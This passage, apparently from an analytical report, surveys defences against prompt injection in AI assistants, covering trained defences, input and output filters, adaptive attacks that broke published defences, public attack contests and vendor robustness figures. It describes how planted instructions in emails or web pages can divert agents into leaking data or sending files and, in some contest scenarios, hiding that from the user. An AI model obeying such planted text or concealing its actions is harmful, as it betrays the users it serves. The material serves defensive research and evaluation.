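Here π is the probability the model now gives an answer, and π₀ is the probability it gave before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and the constant β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. The quantity falls as the right answer becomes more likely and the wrong one less likely. *SecAlign* (2024) says that its method is not a complete solution on its own.

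Larger tests showed that SecAlign can make a model much less useful. *Meta-SecAlign* (Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) applied SecAlign to Llama-3.3-70B and tested the model on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools. Without any attack, the share of tasks the model completed fell from 59.8% to 6.2%. No planted instruction succeeded, but this is weak evidence of security because the model could complete so few tasks at all.

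Much of the problem came from the training examples, which always put the planted instruction at the end of the data. The model had learned to ignore the last instruction it saw, whatever its source. When the system prompt also contained instructions, the user's request came last, so the model ignored it and returned an empty answer.

Meta-SecAlign therefore puts about half of the planted instructions at the beginning. It also trains on the original model's own answers instead of an older model's, so that training changes how the model responds to attacks but not its style. On AgentDojo, the retrained Llama completed 84.5% of tasks, and attacks succeeded 1.9% of the time, down from 14.7% without any defence. Only this model completed more tasks after retraining, while the share fell by one or two percentage points on three others.

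This training can even improve how a model handles harmless commands. When Chen and colleagues asked models to rephrase sentences that contained commands, the undefended model did so correctly 19.8% of the time and the retrained one 78.9%. An email assistant needs this ability to report a colleague's request for a file without sending the file.

The trained model needs no more computation per request than the original. Developers can adjust the strength of the defence without retraining by blending the trained model with the original.

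The method assumes that the software labels each input correctly, and it can't help when an agent must decide for itself which input to follow. Chen and colleagues also report that strong adaptive attacks still succeed against it. They released two trained models, which teams running their own systems can use.

### Training against an automated attacker

StruQ and Meta-SecAlign train on simple planted instructions. A vendor with more resources can search for attacks that work on its current product and train on those, as OpenAI described doing for its Atlas browser in December 2025. OpenAI's automated attacker looks for ways to make the agent carry out harmful tasks that may take tens or hundreds of steps. OpenAI says this attacker found strategies that had not appeared in the company's tests with human attackers or in outside reports.

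When OpenAI retrains the agent, it gives priority to the attacks that currently succeed. Engineers also study records of these attacks to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the prompt and other safeguards. If OpenAI sees outsiders using a new technique, it can imitate it and feed it into the same process.

If OpenAI discovers an attack on the email assistant this month, that attack may fail next month without any action by the user. The approach depends on the vendor finding attacks before serious attackers do. OpenAI has reason to think it can, since it has access to the model's internals, knows its own defences and has a great deal of computing power. But the process never finishes. The post also gives no success rates from before or after the retraining, so readers can't tell how much it helped.

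Google DeepMind also trained its Gemini 2.5 models on adversarial examples. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) report that this made the models harder to attack without noticeably harming their other abilities, contrary to a common belief about adversarial training. They consider such training necessary but clearly not enough by itself, because nobody can list all possible attacks. They also warn that a weak model may resist an attack only because it follows instructions badly. In some cases, models that followed instructions better were easier to attack.

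### Filters before and after the model

A developer can put a filter in front of a hosted model without retraining it, and can update the filter when a new attack becomes known. This makes filters quick to deploy and effective against attacks that many people copy.

A filter of this kind relies on hostile messages looking different from harmless ones. Hines and colleagues point out that a request to transfer fifty dollars is harmless when it comes from the user but an attack when it comes from a stranger's document. The words may be identical, so a filter that judges only the content has little basis for telling them apart. Chen, Piet and colleagues likewise note that filters designed to stop jailbreaks can't catch injections, because an injection may ask for something that seems entirely benign.

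Shi and colleagues tested a perplexity filter, which flags text that a language model rates as very unlikely. It can catch strings of meaningless characters, but an attacker can write in ordinary English instead.

False alarms are the main drawback of filters. Peh writes that the developers of PromptArmor, a filter that uses an off-the-shelf language model, reported that it missed fewer than 1% of attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark and wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of harmless inputs. Even these rates could cause trouble in a real inbox. Suppose that one message in 10,000 is hostile and that the filter flags 1% of the harmless ones. For every 10,000 messages, it would flag about 100 harmless ones and at most one attack. Users who see a hundred mistaken warnings for each real one will soon stop reading them, and if the software silently removes flagged messages, a summary of the inbox will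 leave out harmless ones.

A filter placed after the model checks the answer or tool call before it takes effect. It can detect that the assistant is about to forward the user's files, however the stranger phrased the request. But users sometimes want files forwarded, so the filter also needs the user's request, and it may misjudge whether the action fits. Whether it runs before or after the model, a filter that is itself a language model adds a delay and the cost of another model call.

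### Watching what the message does

Some detectors test a message's effect on a model instead of examining its wording. In a hidden-phrase check, the software gives an incoming email to a separate model, with an instruction to repeat a secret phrase and ignore everything else. If the answer doesn't contain the phrase, the email has probably diverted the model, and the software blocks the email from reaching the assistant. The check works best with a model that is easy to divert, because a model that ignored the instructions in a malicious email would repeat the phrase and the email would pass.

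In *DataSentinel*, Liu, Jia and colleagues (2025) fine-tune a detector of planted instructions to withstand attackers who know about such checks. They treat training as a game, alternately strengthening the planted instructions to escape detection and adjusting the detector to catch them. They report that the detector catches both existing attacks and attacks adapted to it.

The check relies on a message that diverts the assistant also diverting the detector, but the two models have different tasks, so a message may affect only one of them. The check also requires an extra model call for each incoming text, and a harmless email full of instructions might distract the detector and cause a false alarm.

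*MELON* (2025) describes a way to test the assistant itself by running it twice. The normal run includes the user's request and the emails. The second run includes the same emails, but the software replaces the request with a neutral task that normally needs no tools. If the assistant tries to forward files in both runs, the emails must have caused it, because the second run didn't include the user's request.

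The software stores the tool calls from the second run and compares every call in the normal run with them. If *c* is a call from the normal run and *h* a stored one, it reports an attack whenever

sim(*c*, *h*) > θ

for any such pair. The function sim measures how similar two calls are, and θ is a threshold that the developer chooses. A low threshold catches attacks whose details vary between runs but raises more false alarms. A high one does the reverse.

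This method needs no list of known attacks and doesn't depend on suspicious wording. It assumes the stranger's message would cause much the same action whatever the user asked. It roughly doubles the number of model calls, and it can go wrong when the user wants the assistant to act on an email, because Anna's legitimate request might trigger the same tool call in both runs.

### Several imperfect layers

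Shi and colleagues argue that vendors should combine these measures, with defences at every level from the model to the hardware. If a filter misses 5% of hostile messages and the model would comply with 5% without the filter, only 0.25% of attacks succeed, provided that the two failures are independent.

It is reasonable to assume that the filter and the model fail roughly independently when a stranger sends one copied message to thousands of inboxes protected by different products. The assumption fails when an attacker can practise on the product, because he will look for a message that both passes the filter and persuades the model. Once he finds one, his chance of success is no longer 0.25%.

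## What happens when the attacker adapts to the defence?

Most defences against prompt injection are published with a low attack success rate, but many of those rates come from static tests, which use a fixed list of attacks. An attacker who practises on the product has no reason to keep to such a list. Computer scientists had already met this problem in image recognition, where tiny changes to a picture can make a program misclassify it. Nasr and colleagues recall that variants of simple, known attacks regularly broke image-recognition defences, including ones published at leading conferences. They think researchers now test language-model defences less rigorously than they tested image defences ten years ago.

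### Twelve defences, attacked again

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues published the results of attacking twelve defences. For most of these defences, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero. The team, which included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, presented the work at USENIX Security in 2026.

Three of the defences change the prompt: spotlighting, repeating the user's request after the untrusted text, and RPO, which adds a computer-optimised passage against jailbreaks. Three rely on training: StruQ, Meta-SecAlign and Circuit Breakers. Circuit Breakers, like RPO, targets jailbreaks. Four are filters: Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor. The other two, DataSentinel and MELON, check whether a text has diverted a model.

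For each defence, the team chose the kind of attack it thought most likely to work. In the automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposes a text, tries it on the defended system, scores the result and uses the score to propose a better one. In the "search" version, a language model revised earlier attempts for up to 800 tries per scenario. In another version, the team also retrained the attacking model on its own results. Separately, more than 500 people took part in a competition with $20,000 in prizes.

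Static attacks had succeeded as little as 1% of the time against spotlighting and repetition, but the search succeeded at least 95% of the time against both. Against Meta-SecAlign, the success rate rose from 2% to 96%, and StruQ failed in every case tested. Jailbreaks succeeded 98% of the time against RPO and 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers. Three of the four filters let through more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth, PIGuard, let through 71%. The attacker got past DataSentinel every time. Against MELON, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any knowledge of the defence and 95% of the time once the attacking program had the published description. Kerckhoffs told designers to expect attackers to know how a defence works.

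These headline figures depend on the model behind the defence. The table gives results on tasks from the AgentDojo benchmark for two of the models, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's smaller GPT-5 Mini.

| Defence | Tasks completed without attack, Gemini | Static attacks, Gemini | Adaptive search, Gemini | Adaptive search, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
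| Repeated request | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PromptGuard | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

Static attacks against GPT-5 Mini never succeeded in any of these eight set-ups, including the one with no defence. A vendor who ran only the static test on GPT-5 Mini could therefore have advertised a perfect score for any of these products. PIGuard had a better result, but it also cut the number of tasks Gemini completed by about half.

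People found attacks that the search missed. On the 29 scenarios that both faced, the search succeeded in 69% and the competitors collectively in 100%. The comparison favours the people, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of up to several hundred competitors broke it, while the search had a single run. Only three competitors attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search. If an automated search finds no attack on a popular product, one of the many people who try to break it may still find one.

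### How generous was the test?

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, a usual assumption in security research, because they wanted to know whether each defence works, not how hard it is to break. A buyer may care about both, and most of these defences took few tries to break. In the scenarios where the search succeeded against Gemini, the median number of tries was 13 with no defence and 14 with spotlighting, and no defence raised it above 46. GPT-5 Mini was harder to break, with medians between 38 and 110 tries, and in many scenarios the search ran out of tries. The team believes that more tries would have broken those as well, but did not test this.

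The attackers had another advantage against filters, because their search received the filter's verdict and its confidence score. Outsiders often can't see that score. The human competitors weren't told which defence, if any, they faced, though they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls as it worked. They still produced 123 successful injections against the filters in the strictest setting.

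The success rates cannot be used to rank the defences. No common test existed, so Nasr and colleagues generally used the benchmark from each defence's original paper. Those benchmarks involve different tasks, such as making a model print a fixed phrase or making an agent send an email. The researchers say they wanted to show that current evaluations mislead, not to compare defences, and they mostly attacked each defence on its own. They left out designs that fix an agent's plan before it reads untrusted text, because most of the chosen attacks would have been certain to fail. The results are therefore not evidence against limits enforced outside the model, and they come from 2025 models.

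Earlier work with different methods supports the same conclusion. *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents* (Zhan, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight defences on two small open models, and every defence failed against adapted attacks more than half the time. On one model, ordinary attacks had succeeded only 9% of the time without any defence. A detector that caught 61% of ordinary attacks caught 1% of the adapted ones on one model and 10% on the other. But the attackers could read the internals of both the agent and its defences, which a stranger attacking a hosted product can't do, so this study alone would prove little about commercial assistants.

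The gap between static and adaptive results is not always as large as the jump from 2% to 96%. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the most successful static attack on each of several defences with the most successful adaptive one. The average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8% on a small Qwen model, and by 11.5 percentage points on a Llama model. The static figures were still far too low, even though these attackers could see only what the defended agent did.

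### Attacks on an email assistant

Microsoft ran a public contest to attack an email assistant almost identical to the one in the earlier examples. The assistant could read a simulated user's inbox and send mail. Participants wrote an email to the user and won if it made the assistant send a message the user had not asked for. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, the organisers told participants which defences they faced: spotlighting, Microsoft's Prompt Shields classifier, a language model acting as judge, a detector that reads the assistant's internal state, and all of them together.

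The contest was harder than a real attack in one respect, because participants could see whether each stage of their attack had worked, but not the assistant's replies. The winner said that a real attacker would first practise on his own account, where he could read the replies.

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) reports that 621 people registered for the first round and made 370,724 attempts, of which fewer than 1% succeeded from start to finish. A vendor could truthfully describe this as blocking 99% of attacks by informed adversaries, even though many of the attempts came from the same teams learning what worked. The researchers therefore also counted how many of the teams that tried a level eventually solved it. On the level where attackers had to make an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini leak a figure from another email, 60% of teams beat the classifier, 53%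 beat spotlighting, 44% beat the internal detector and 32% beat the judge.

The teams that succeeded against the classifier needed 89 attempts on average, and those that succeeded against the judge needed 506. The judge was a much better defence by this measure, and it would probably have stopped most people who were not competing for a prize, because sending 500 emails by hand is a lot of work. A program could send that many with very little effort.

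The recorded attacks also show how much a static test's result depends on which attacks it includes. When Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed them against models that had not been in the contest, GPT-5 failed 22.8% of the time, compared with at most 0.2% on the usual benchmarks. Meta-SecAlign failed 32% of the time, compared with under 5%. The replayed attacks could not adapt to these models, but hundreds of people had written them, and many read like ordinary work email. A static test with varied attacks can be a useful warning, but it still leaves out the new attacks an attacker would write next.

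### What a failed attack proves

A successful attack proves that a defence can be broken, and others can repeat it. But when an attack fails, the defence may be sound, or the attacker may have given up early, lacked skill or tried the wrong thing. Nasr and colleagues conclude that even a good evaluation can only "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (Deep, Emmons and colleagues, 2026) shows that defences can pass a short test and fail a longer one. The researchers hid three secrets in a system prompt and had an automated attacker pose as a user and try to extract them, with ten attempts per round. This is closer to a jailbreak than to a hostile email, but several of the defences are the same. After 25 rounds, none of the defended versions had failed completely. A filter on incoming text then failed in round 39, and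 written security rules in round 49. Marking the user's text worked until round 84. A written ranking of instructions lasted until round 247, and security rules repeated at both ends of the prompt until round 277, so both would have passed a 200-round test.

Most of the team works for Swept AI, which sells security testing, and the paper advises companies to keep sensitive AI systems internal until tools such as Swept AI's have verified their safeguards. This conflict of interest is a reason to discount that advice. The paper's finding that defences fail under longer attack agrees with the other studies, whose authors had no such product to recommend.

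The same paper's result for a defence that survived needs more caution. A simple program that checked each reply for text from the system prompt allowed no recorded leaks. Deep and colleagues count 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 they describe would make 30,000. The test counted a leak mainly when a secret or a run of words from the prompt appeared in the reply, and the filter blocked replies on almost the same basis. As the team acknowledges, a reply that revealed a secret in altered form could have passed the filter and gone uncounted. The result does support the narrower but still valuable claim that no amount of persuasion changes the outcome of an exact text match.

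A model that resists every attack in a test can also fail against a stronger attacker. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) used groups of AI agents at Google DeepMind to search together for injections in 100 scenarios. When three weaker Gemini models attacked the newest, Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. When Argon attacked a copy of itself, the copy resisted in 87% of scenarios, and in only 66% when the attacker had up to 320 attempts. Google's defences outside the model were switched off, and the attacker's goals were harmless actions unrelated to the user's task, so these results don't measure how often real theft would succeed. The 100% result applies only to the three weaker attackers, and future attackers may have better models.

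Some developers of new defences report that their work withstands adaptive attack. *WARD* (2026) reports that its filter for web-browsing agents still detected nearly all attacks when an automated attacker targeted the filter itself. *MINE* (2026) presents a way to remove suspicious passages from documents, and reports the best accuracy of any defence tested against an attacker who knew its algorithm and settings. The gated attention described earlier, which held trained attackers to 10% on one model and 1% on another, may also withstand adaptive attack. In each case, the defence's developers also chose or designed the attack. Testing their own work is a reasonable first step, and one that Nasr and colleagues recommend, but Meta-SecAlign and MELON also looked strong until outsiders tried to break them.

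*RAISED* (2026) presents a training method against prompt injection and tests the trained models with an existing adaptive attack. In most cases the attack never succeeded even once, so it had no success to learn from. The paper states that "a failed optimization run is not evidence of adaptive robustness" and claims protection only against static attacks.

Failed attacks are stronger evidence that a defence works when the attackers are skilled, independent of the vendor, informed about the defence and have a long time to try. People trust established ciphers largely because many experts have spent years failing to break them. Most of the defences discussed here are less than three years old, and few have faced a serious attempt by outsiders to break them.

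### Do several layers multiply protection?

A filter and a model that each fail 5% of the time let through 0.25% of attacks only if their failures are independent. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the general formula. Let *p*₁ and *p*₂ be the shares of messages that get past each layer, and let ρ be the correlation between the two failures. The share that gets past both is

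*p*₁*p*₂ + ρ √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁) *p*₂(1 − *p*₂) )

If two layers each miss 5% of attacks and fail independently, 0.25% of attacks get past both. Even a moderate correlation of 0.5 between their failures raises that to about 2.6%, roughly ten times as many. With a correlation of 1, the figure is 5%, so the second layer stops nothing that the first misses.

Safeguards' errors can be substantially correlated even before an attacker adapts. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, Yang (2026) tested safeguards that check an agent's proposed actions, using a set that included 560 actions they should have blocked. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of these. Both missed the same action in 5.2% of cases, compared with the 1.1% expected if their errors were independent. Yang calculates the equivalent number of independent layers by dividing the logarithm of the joint miss rate by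 the logarithm of the typical single-layer miss rate. Here ln 0.052 / ln 0.105 is about 1.3, so the two judges together give about as much protection as 1.3 independent ones.

A judge combined with a set of fixed rules did much better. The rules alone missed 13.4%, and the pair missed 1.3%, almost exactly the product of their separate miss rates. This is probably because rules that match patterns in text and models that judge meaning tend to fail on different cases, although some of the overlap between judges may just reflect hard cases. Yang warns that none of this holds for an attacker who knows the rules, since he can write an action that matches none of them. On an unfamiliar set of actions, the rules missed 52.9% even without an attacker.

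ρ describes a particular collection of messages, so it may not hold when an adaptive attacker chooses which messages to send. Zhan and colleagues found that an attack built for one defence usually worked best against that defence. This suggests that layering defences could help, but they did not test attacks built for a combination of defences.

Alotaibi and Ahmed attacked a complete stack of seven safeguards against jailbreaks, mainly on Vicuna-7B, an old and weakly protected model. Wherever the data allowed a comparison, attacks got through the full stack more often than predicted by combining the results of attacks on each safeguard separately. The stack also refused 83% of harmless test requests, compared with a predicted 60%. Only one safeguard, a separate model that judges prompts and answers, made a large difference to the main attack, cutting its success rate from 74% to 3%. A second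 kind of attack got past that safeguard 19% of the time with a thirtieth of the effort.

Layers that share a weakness can fail together. Several of the seven safeguards depend on the behaviour of the model they protect, so a prompt that makes the model behave unusually may disrupt them all. Two filters trained on similar lists of known attacks could also miss the same attacks. Adding a layer that the attacker already defeats almost every time doesn't help either. The search succeeded in 61% of scenarios when Nasr and colleagues put PIGuard in front of an ordinary Llama model, and in 64% when they used the version with Meta-SecAlign's training.

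Still, layering defences helped in the email contest. On the level described above, between 32% and 60% of teams beat each single defence, while 17% beat all of them combined. Multiplying the four rates, which assumes the defences fail independently, would have predicted about 4%. The comparison is rough because different teams attempted different levels, but a team that is good at beating one defence is probably good at beating the others, which alone would make the failures correlated.

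Microsoft then improved almost every defence, blocked paraphrases of the attacks that had worked and ran a five-week second round. Nobody beat the full combination on GPT-4o-mini. This is among the best results for any such combination against informed human attackers. But the second round had fewer participants and used only the two simpler inbox arrangements. Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say which of the many changes helped, and they count the new, harder attacks from that round as evidence that the attackers had improved too.

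Deep and colleagues also found that layering defences limits the damage. When they combined every defence except the check on outgoing text, 23 of 5,000 attacks leaked something, but the worst leak scored 0.10 on a scale where each secret counts for 0.30, so no attack extracted a full secret. Each of these defences had failed badly on its own in fewer than 3,000 attempts. The team recommends using such layers alongside the check on outgoing text, not in place of it.

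Layers of defence can delay an attacker, sometimes for a long time, and they delay attackers longer when they work in different ways. But a vendor can't calculate the combined protection by measuring how often attacks get past each layer separately and multiplying the rates. It has to have attackers test the whole product, and even if they fail, a different attack might succeed.

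## How much safer are the newest models, and what does a low success rate promise?

The models that Nasr and colleagues attacked date from 2025, and vendors have kept training against prompt injection since then. Attacks now succeed far less often in the tests that vendors publish. Some of the best results appear in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report on the model's abilities and safety released with it in July. These results are a good starting point for arguing that tuning and good filters can protect a product, because the attack success rates are very low and one is zero.

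### Attacks collected in contests

Gray Swan, a security firm, holds public contests in which people attack AI agents for prize money. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes one in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. Each scenario gave an agent an ordinary task, such as checking the user's inbox for urgent messages, and let the attacker write one piece of the text the agent would read. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid this from the user in its answer. Attackers succeeded in 0.5% of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, and in 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, the least resistant.

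Gray Swan then worked with Anthropic, other developers and the British and American government institutes that test AI to build a benchmark from 28 new scenarios. Its attacks try to make an agent do something irreversible, such as leaking private data or spending money. Anthropic's test used 1,130 of these attacks, chosen because they tended to work on more than one model. Anthropic ran its own models without the extra safeguards in its products, but it reached other companies' models through their public services, which may include some safeguards.

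A single attempt succeeded 0.2% of the time against Opus 5, 0.5% against its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and 3.1% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Within 15 attempts, the rates were 2.0%, 5.5% and 20.0%. A single attempt against Sol was therefore more likely to succeed than a series of 15 against Opus 5.

The difference in safeguards can't explain Anthropic's lead, because any effect it had would favour the other companies. The results may still overstate the robustness of models from every developer that took part in the earlier contest. Gray Swan later gave these developers the attacks on their own models, to help them make the models more robust, so they had examples of how contestants write.

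OpenAI reports a similar improvement for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), Gray Swan tested the model, with safeguards on, against 1,810 attacks from its contests earlier in the year. The estimated chance of success within 15 attempts was 8.5%, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Sol's rate on Anthropic's shorter list was 20.0%, so the two lists differ in difficulty, and Astra's 8.5% shouldn't be ranked against Opus 5's 2.0%. It is fairer to compare each company's new model with its old one on the same list. Both companies cut the rate within 15 attempts to roughly a third.

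OpenAI's internal test shows a much larger gain. An automated attacker called GPT-Red tried to redirect the model, and the share of attempts that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, making successful attacks about 18 times rarer. But OpenAI also used similar automated attackers to train Astra, and a model should do best against the kind of attacker it was trained on. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra "significantly more robust to prompt injections" than Sol. Both tests support that, but the threefold improvement on attacks from outside the company is probably the better guide to how well Astra would resist an attack in a stranger's email.

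These gains seem to come more from deliberate training than from general ability. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak and statistically insignificant correlation between the contest models' resistance to attack and their scores on a hard science exam. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Kimi K2 scored about the same on the exam, yet attackers succeeded nearly twice as often against Gemini. This supports the case for tuning, because it suggests that vendors can noticeably improve a model's resistance by working on it.

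### The browser tests

Anthropic runs a separate test for agents that use a web browser. For the release of Opus 4.8 in May, Anthropic had professional attackers search for injections that worked in complex web pages, then selected 129 test environments. Each model faced ten attempts per environment. Against Opus 4.8, 31.5% of attempts succeeded without safeguards and 0.5% with them.

In July, Anthropic published results for Opus 5, again on 129 environments. Opus 4.8's results without safeguards were identical to those in May, so the attacks were almost certainly the same. This time the company switched on "auto mode", its strongest set of safeguards, which combines two filters. One inspects what a tool returns before the model acts on it, and the other inspects the model's tool calls and blocks any that look dangerous. The table gives the July results for models that write out their reasoning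 before they act.

| Model | Successful attempts, model alone | Environments broken, model alone | Environments broken, auto mode on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 1 of 129 |
| Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Opus 5 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

The zeros are due in large part to the filters. Mythos 5 failed in more than half of the environments by itself and in none with auto mode on. Opus 5 is far more resistant, but with the filters running, the two models performed almost the same on this test. Anthropic doesn't report alongside these results how often auto mode blocked something harmless, so it is hard to judge how much the protection disrupts legitimate use.

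A company that builds a product on a vendor's model may not get those filters. VentureBeat noted that the 0.5% for Opus 4.8 applied to Anthropic's own browser products, and that developers who rent access to the model get it without the safeguards. If such a developer built the email assistant on Opus 5 and added no filters, the relevant results would be those for the model alone.

Newer models have not always been safer. In the May results, 5.9% of browser attempts succeeded against Mythos Preview without safeguards, compared with 29.7% against the later Mythos 5. On a test with coding agents, single attempts succeeded 2.34% of the time against Opus 4.7 and 7.03% against Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged a slight regression even with safeguards on, and said it preferred Opus 4.8's balance between resistance and false alarms. The rate on the coding test then fell to 0.56% with Opus 5. A customer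 whose vendor replaces the model every few months can't assume an earlier model's rate still applies.

### What better instructions achieved

Anthropic also has evidence that the wording of a system prompt matters. It gave Opus 5 harmful requests in seven languages, first with no system prompt and then with the one from its consumer chat service, which includes safety instructions. The share of responses that gave no harmful help rose from 96.34% to 98.54%, so failures fell by 60%. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 0.09% to 0.47%, which is still low. In longer simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, the model handled 90% appropriately with the system prompt, up from 69% without it, though each figure has a margin of error of nine percentage points.

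The comparison isn't perfectly clean, because the results without a system prompt mix runs with and without written-out reasoning, while every run on the chat service included it. Still, the improvement appears in several kinds of test, and Anthropic's own reviewers saw fewer of the faults that the new instructions addressed. Such instructions are clearly worth writing. But the harmful requests in these tests came from the user, so the results don't show how well the same instructions would work against harmful requests in a stranger's email.

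OpenAI tested an instruction more directly relevant to agents, a "confirmation policy" that tells the model when to stop and ask for the user's approval, for example before a purchase. OpenAI placed its models in simulated office software with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, then counted harmful outcomes. The policy cut the rate of unauthorised transactions from 38.0% to 7.4% for Sol and from 6.8% to 4.3% for Astra. It did not reduce Astra's rate of data leaks, which was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

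These tasks made it easy for the agent to make mistakes, and a reminder to ask first is a sensible way to reduce careless errors. The tasks did not include an attacker who had read the policy and was trying to persuade the model to break it.

### From one attempt to fifteen

Suppose that every attempt has the same chance *p* of success and that attempts are independent, like rolls of a die. The chance of at least one success within *k* attempts is then

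1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

For Opus 5, with *p* = 0.2% and *k* = 15, the formula gives about 3.0%, but Anthropic reports 2.0%. Rounding doesn't explain the gap, because even 0.15%, the lowest rate that rounds to 0.2%, would give 2.2%. For Sol, the formula gives about 38%, nearly twice the reported 20.0%.

The gap grows with the number of attempts. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that on an older Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack succeeded 4.7% of the time, and at least one of 100 attempts succeeded 63% of the time. If the attempts had been independent, at least one would almost always have succeeded. The next table compares the formula with several published results. Its rows come from three different tests, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful.

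| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | If independent | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5, contest attacks | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| Opus 4.8, contest attacks | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, contest attacks | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Opus 4.5, older benchmark | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Opus 5, coding agents | 0.56% | 200 | 67% | 32.5% |
| Opus 4.8, coding agents | 7.03% | 200 | over 99.9% | 57.5% |

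The main reason is that a model may be almost impossible to divert in one scenario and fairly easy to divert in another, and the published rate averages over both. Repeated attempts mostly add successes in easy scenarios where the attacker has already succeeded, and keep failing in hard ones.

A made-up case shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose that Opus 5 never fails in 27 of the 28 scenarios, and that 5.6% of attempts succeed in the last one. Averaged over all 28, a single attempt succeeds 0.2% of the time. At least one of 15 independent attempts on the weak scenario succeeds 58% of the time, which averages to 2.1% over all 28. Both averages are very close to the figures Anthropic published. Many other mixtures would fit as well, so this isn't evidence of how Opus 5 actually failed. But an attacker who knew about the weak scenario would ignore the other 27 and have a 58% chance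 of success within 15 tries.

The browser results show the same clustering. Ten attempts in each of 129 environments make 1,290, of which about 48 (3.70%) succeeded against Opus 5 alone. Those successes occurred in only 11 environments, compared with the roughly 40 expected if they had been spread at random.

Correlation makes a patient attacker less successful than the simple formula predicts, but it also means that an attack that has worked once will probably work again. When Dziemian and colleagues re-ran successful attacks on the same models, at least half of those on the Claude and GPT models worked a second time. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security explained that a working attack keeps working because the model's parameters stay fixed until the vendor changes them. Once someone has found a message that diverts the email assistant, the 0.2% average is a poor estimate of the next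 recipient's risk.

Working attacks can also carry over to other tasks and other vendors' models. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical attacks that together covered 21 scenarios and nine models. The 44 recorded attacks that broke Opus 4.5 succeeded between 44% and 81% of the time against each of the other models in the study. An attacker who works out how to beat the most resistant product may therefore be able to beat several others with little extra work.

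A low success rate per attempt can also hide how many tasks are vulnerable. In the contest, only 0.5% of attempts against Opus 4.5 succeeded, but contestants collectively broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios. For every model, the number of successes kept rising roughly linearly with the number of attempts. Attempts could still be correlated, because the count includes repeated successes in scenarios that someone had already broken.

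The newer benchmark is also a static test, because its 15 attempts come from a list of recorded attacks. Anthropic warns in the Opus 5 card that such lists "can provide a false sense of security".

For this reason it also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from its attempts. In the coding test, Shade had 200 tries at each of 40 scenarios. It succeeded at least once in 13 scenarios against Opus 5 alone, and in four with the filter on incoming text switched on. Even in this test, Shade attacked Opus 5 with methods it had learned on earlier models.

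Anthropic points out that these conditions favour the attacker, since real attackers usually don't know the exact task the agent is performing, and repeated attempts increase the risk of detection. Dziemian and colleagues say much the same of their contest, where attackers could see the whole conversation and knew which action they had to cause. They regard their rates as an upper bound for attacks that must succeed within a single exchange. The argument is fair for an attacker who sends a few hostile emails to strangers, but weaker for one who first tests them on his own inbox.

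### What zero failures can show

The failure rate of zero in 129 environments is an estimate, just as 0.2% is. Suppose the environments were a random sample of all the web pages where someone might attack the agent, and the agent would fail on a share *p* of those pages. The chance of seeing no failures would then be (1 − *p*)¹²⁹. If *p* were 1%, a test of this size would still show no failures about 27% of the time.

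The usual way to state the uncertainty is to find the largest *p* that would still give a perfect result at least 5% of the time:

(1 − *p*)¹²⁹ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/129) ≈ 2.3%

Dividing three by the number of trials gives a quick approximation, and 3/129 is also 2.3%. So even on this favourable assumption, zero failures are compatible with a failure on about one hostile page in 43. Using all 1,290 attempts would wrongly lower the bound to about 0.23%, because the ten attempts in each environment are strongly correlated, as the clustered successes against Opus 5 alone show. Together, the ten provide little more information than one about how the agent would do elsewhere.

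The random-sample assumption is the bigger problem. It works for a factory that tests 129 light bulbs from a large batch, because nobody picks out the faulty bulbs to give to customers. But an attacker looks for weak pages, even if only one in a thousand is weak. A bound on the average doesn't tell us whether such a page exists or how long it would take to find.

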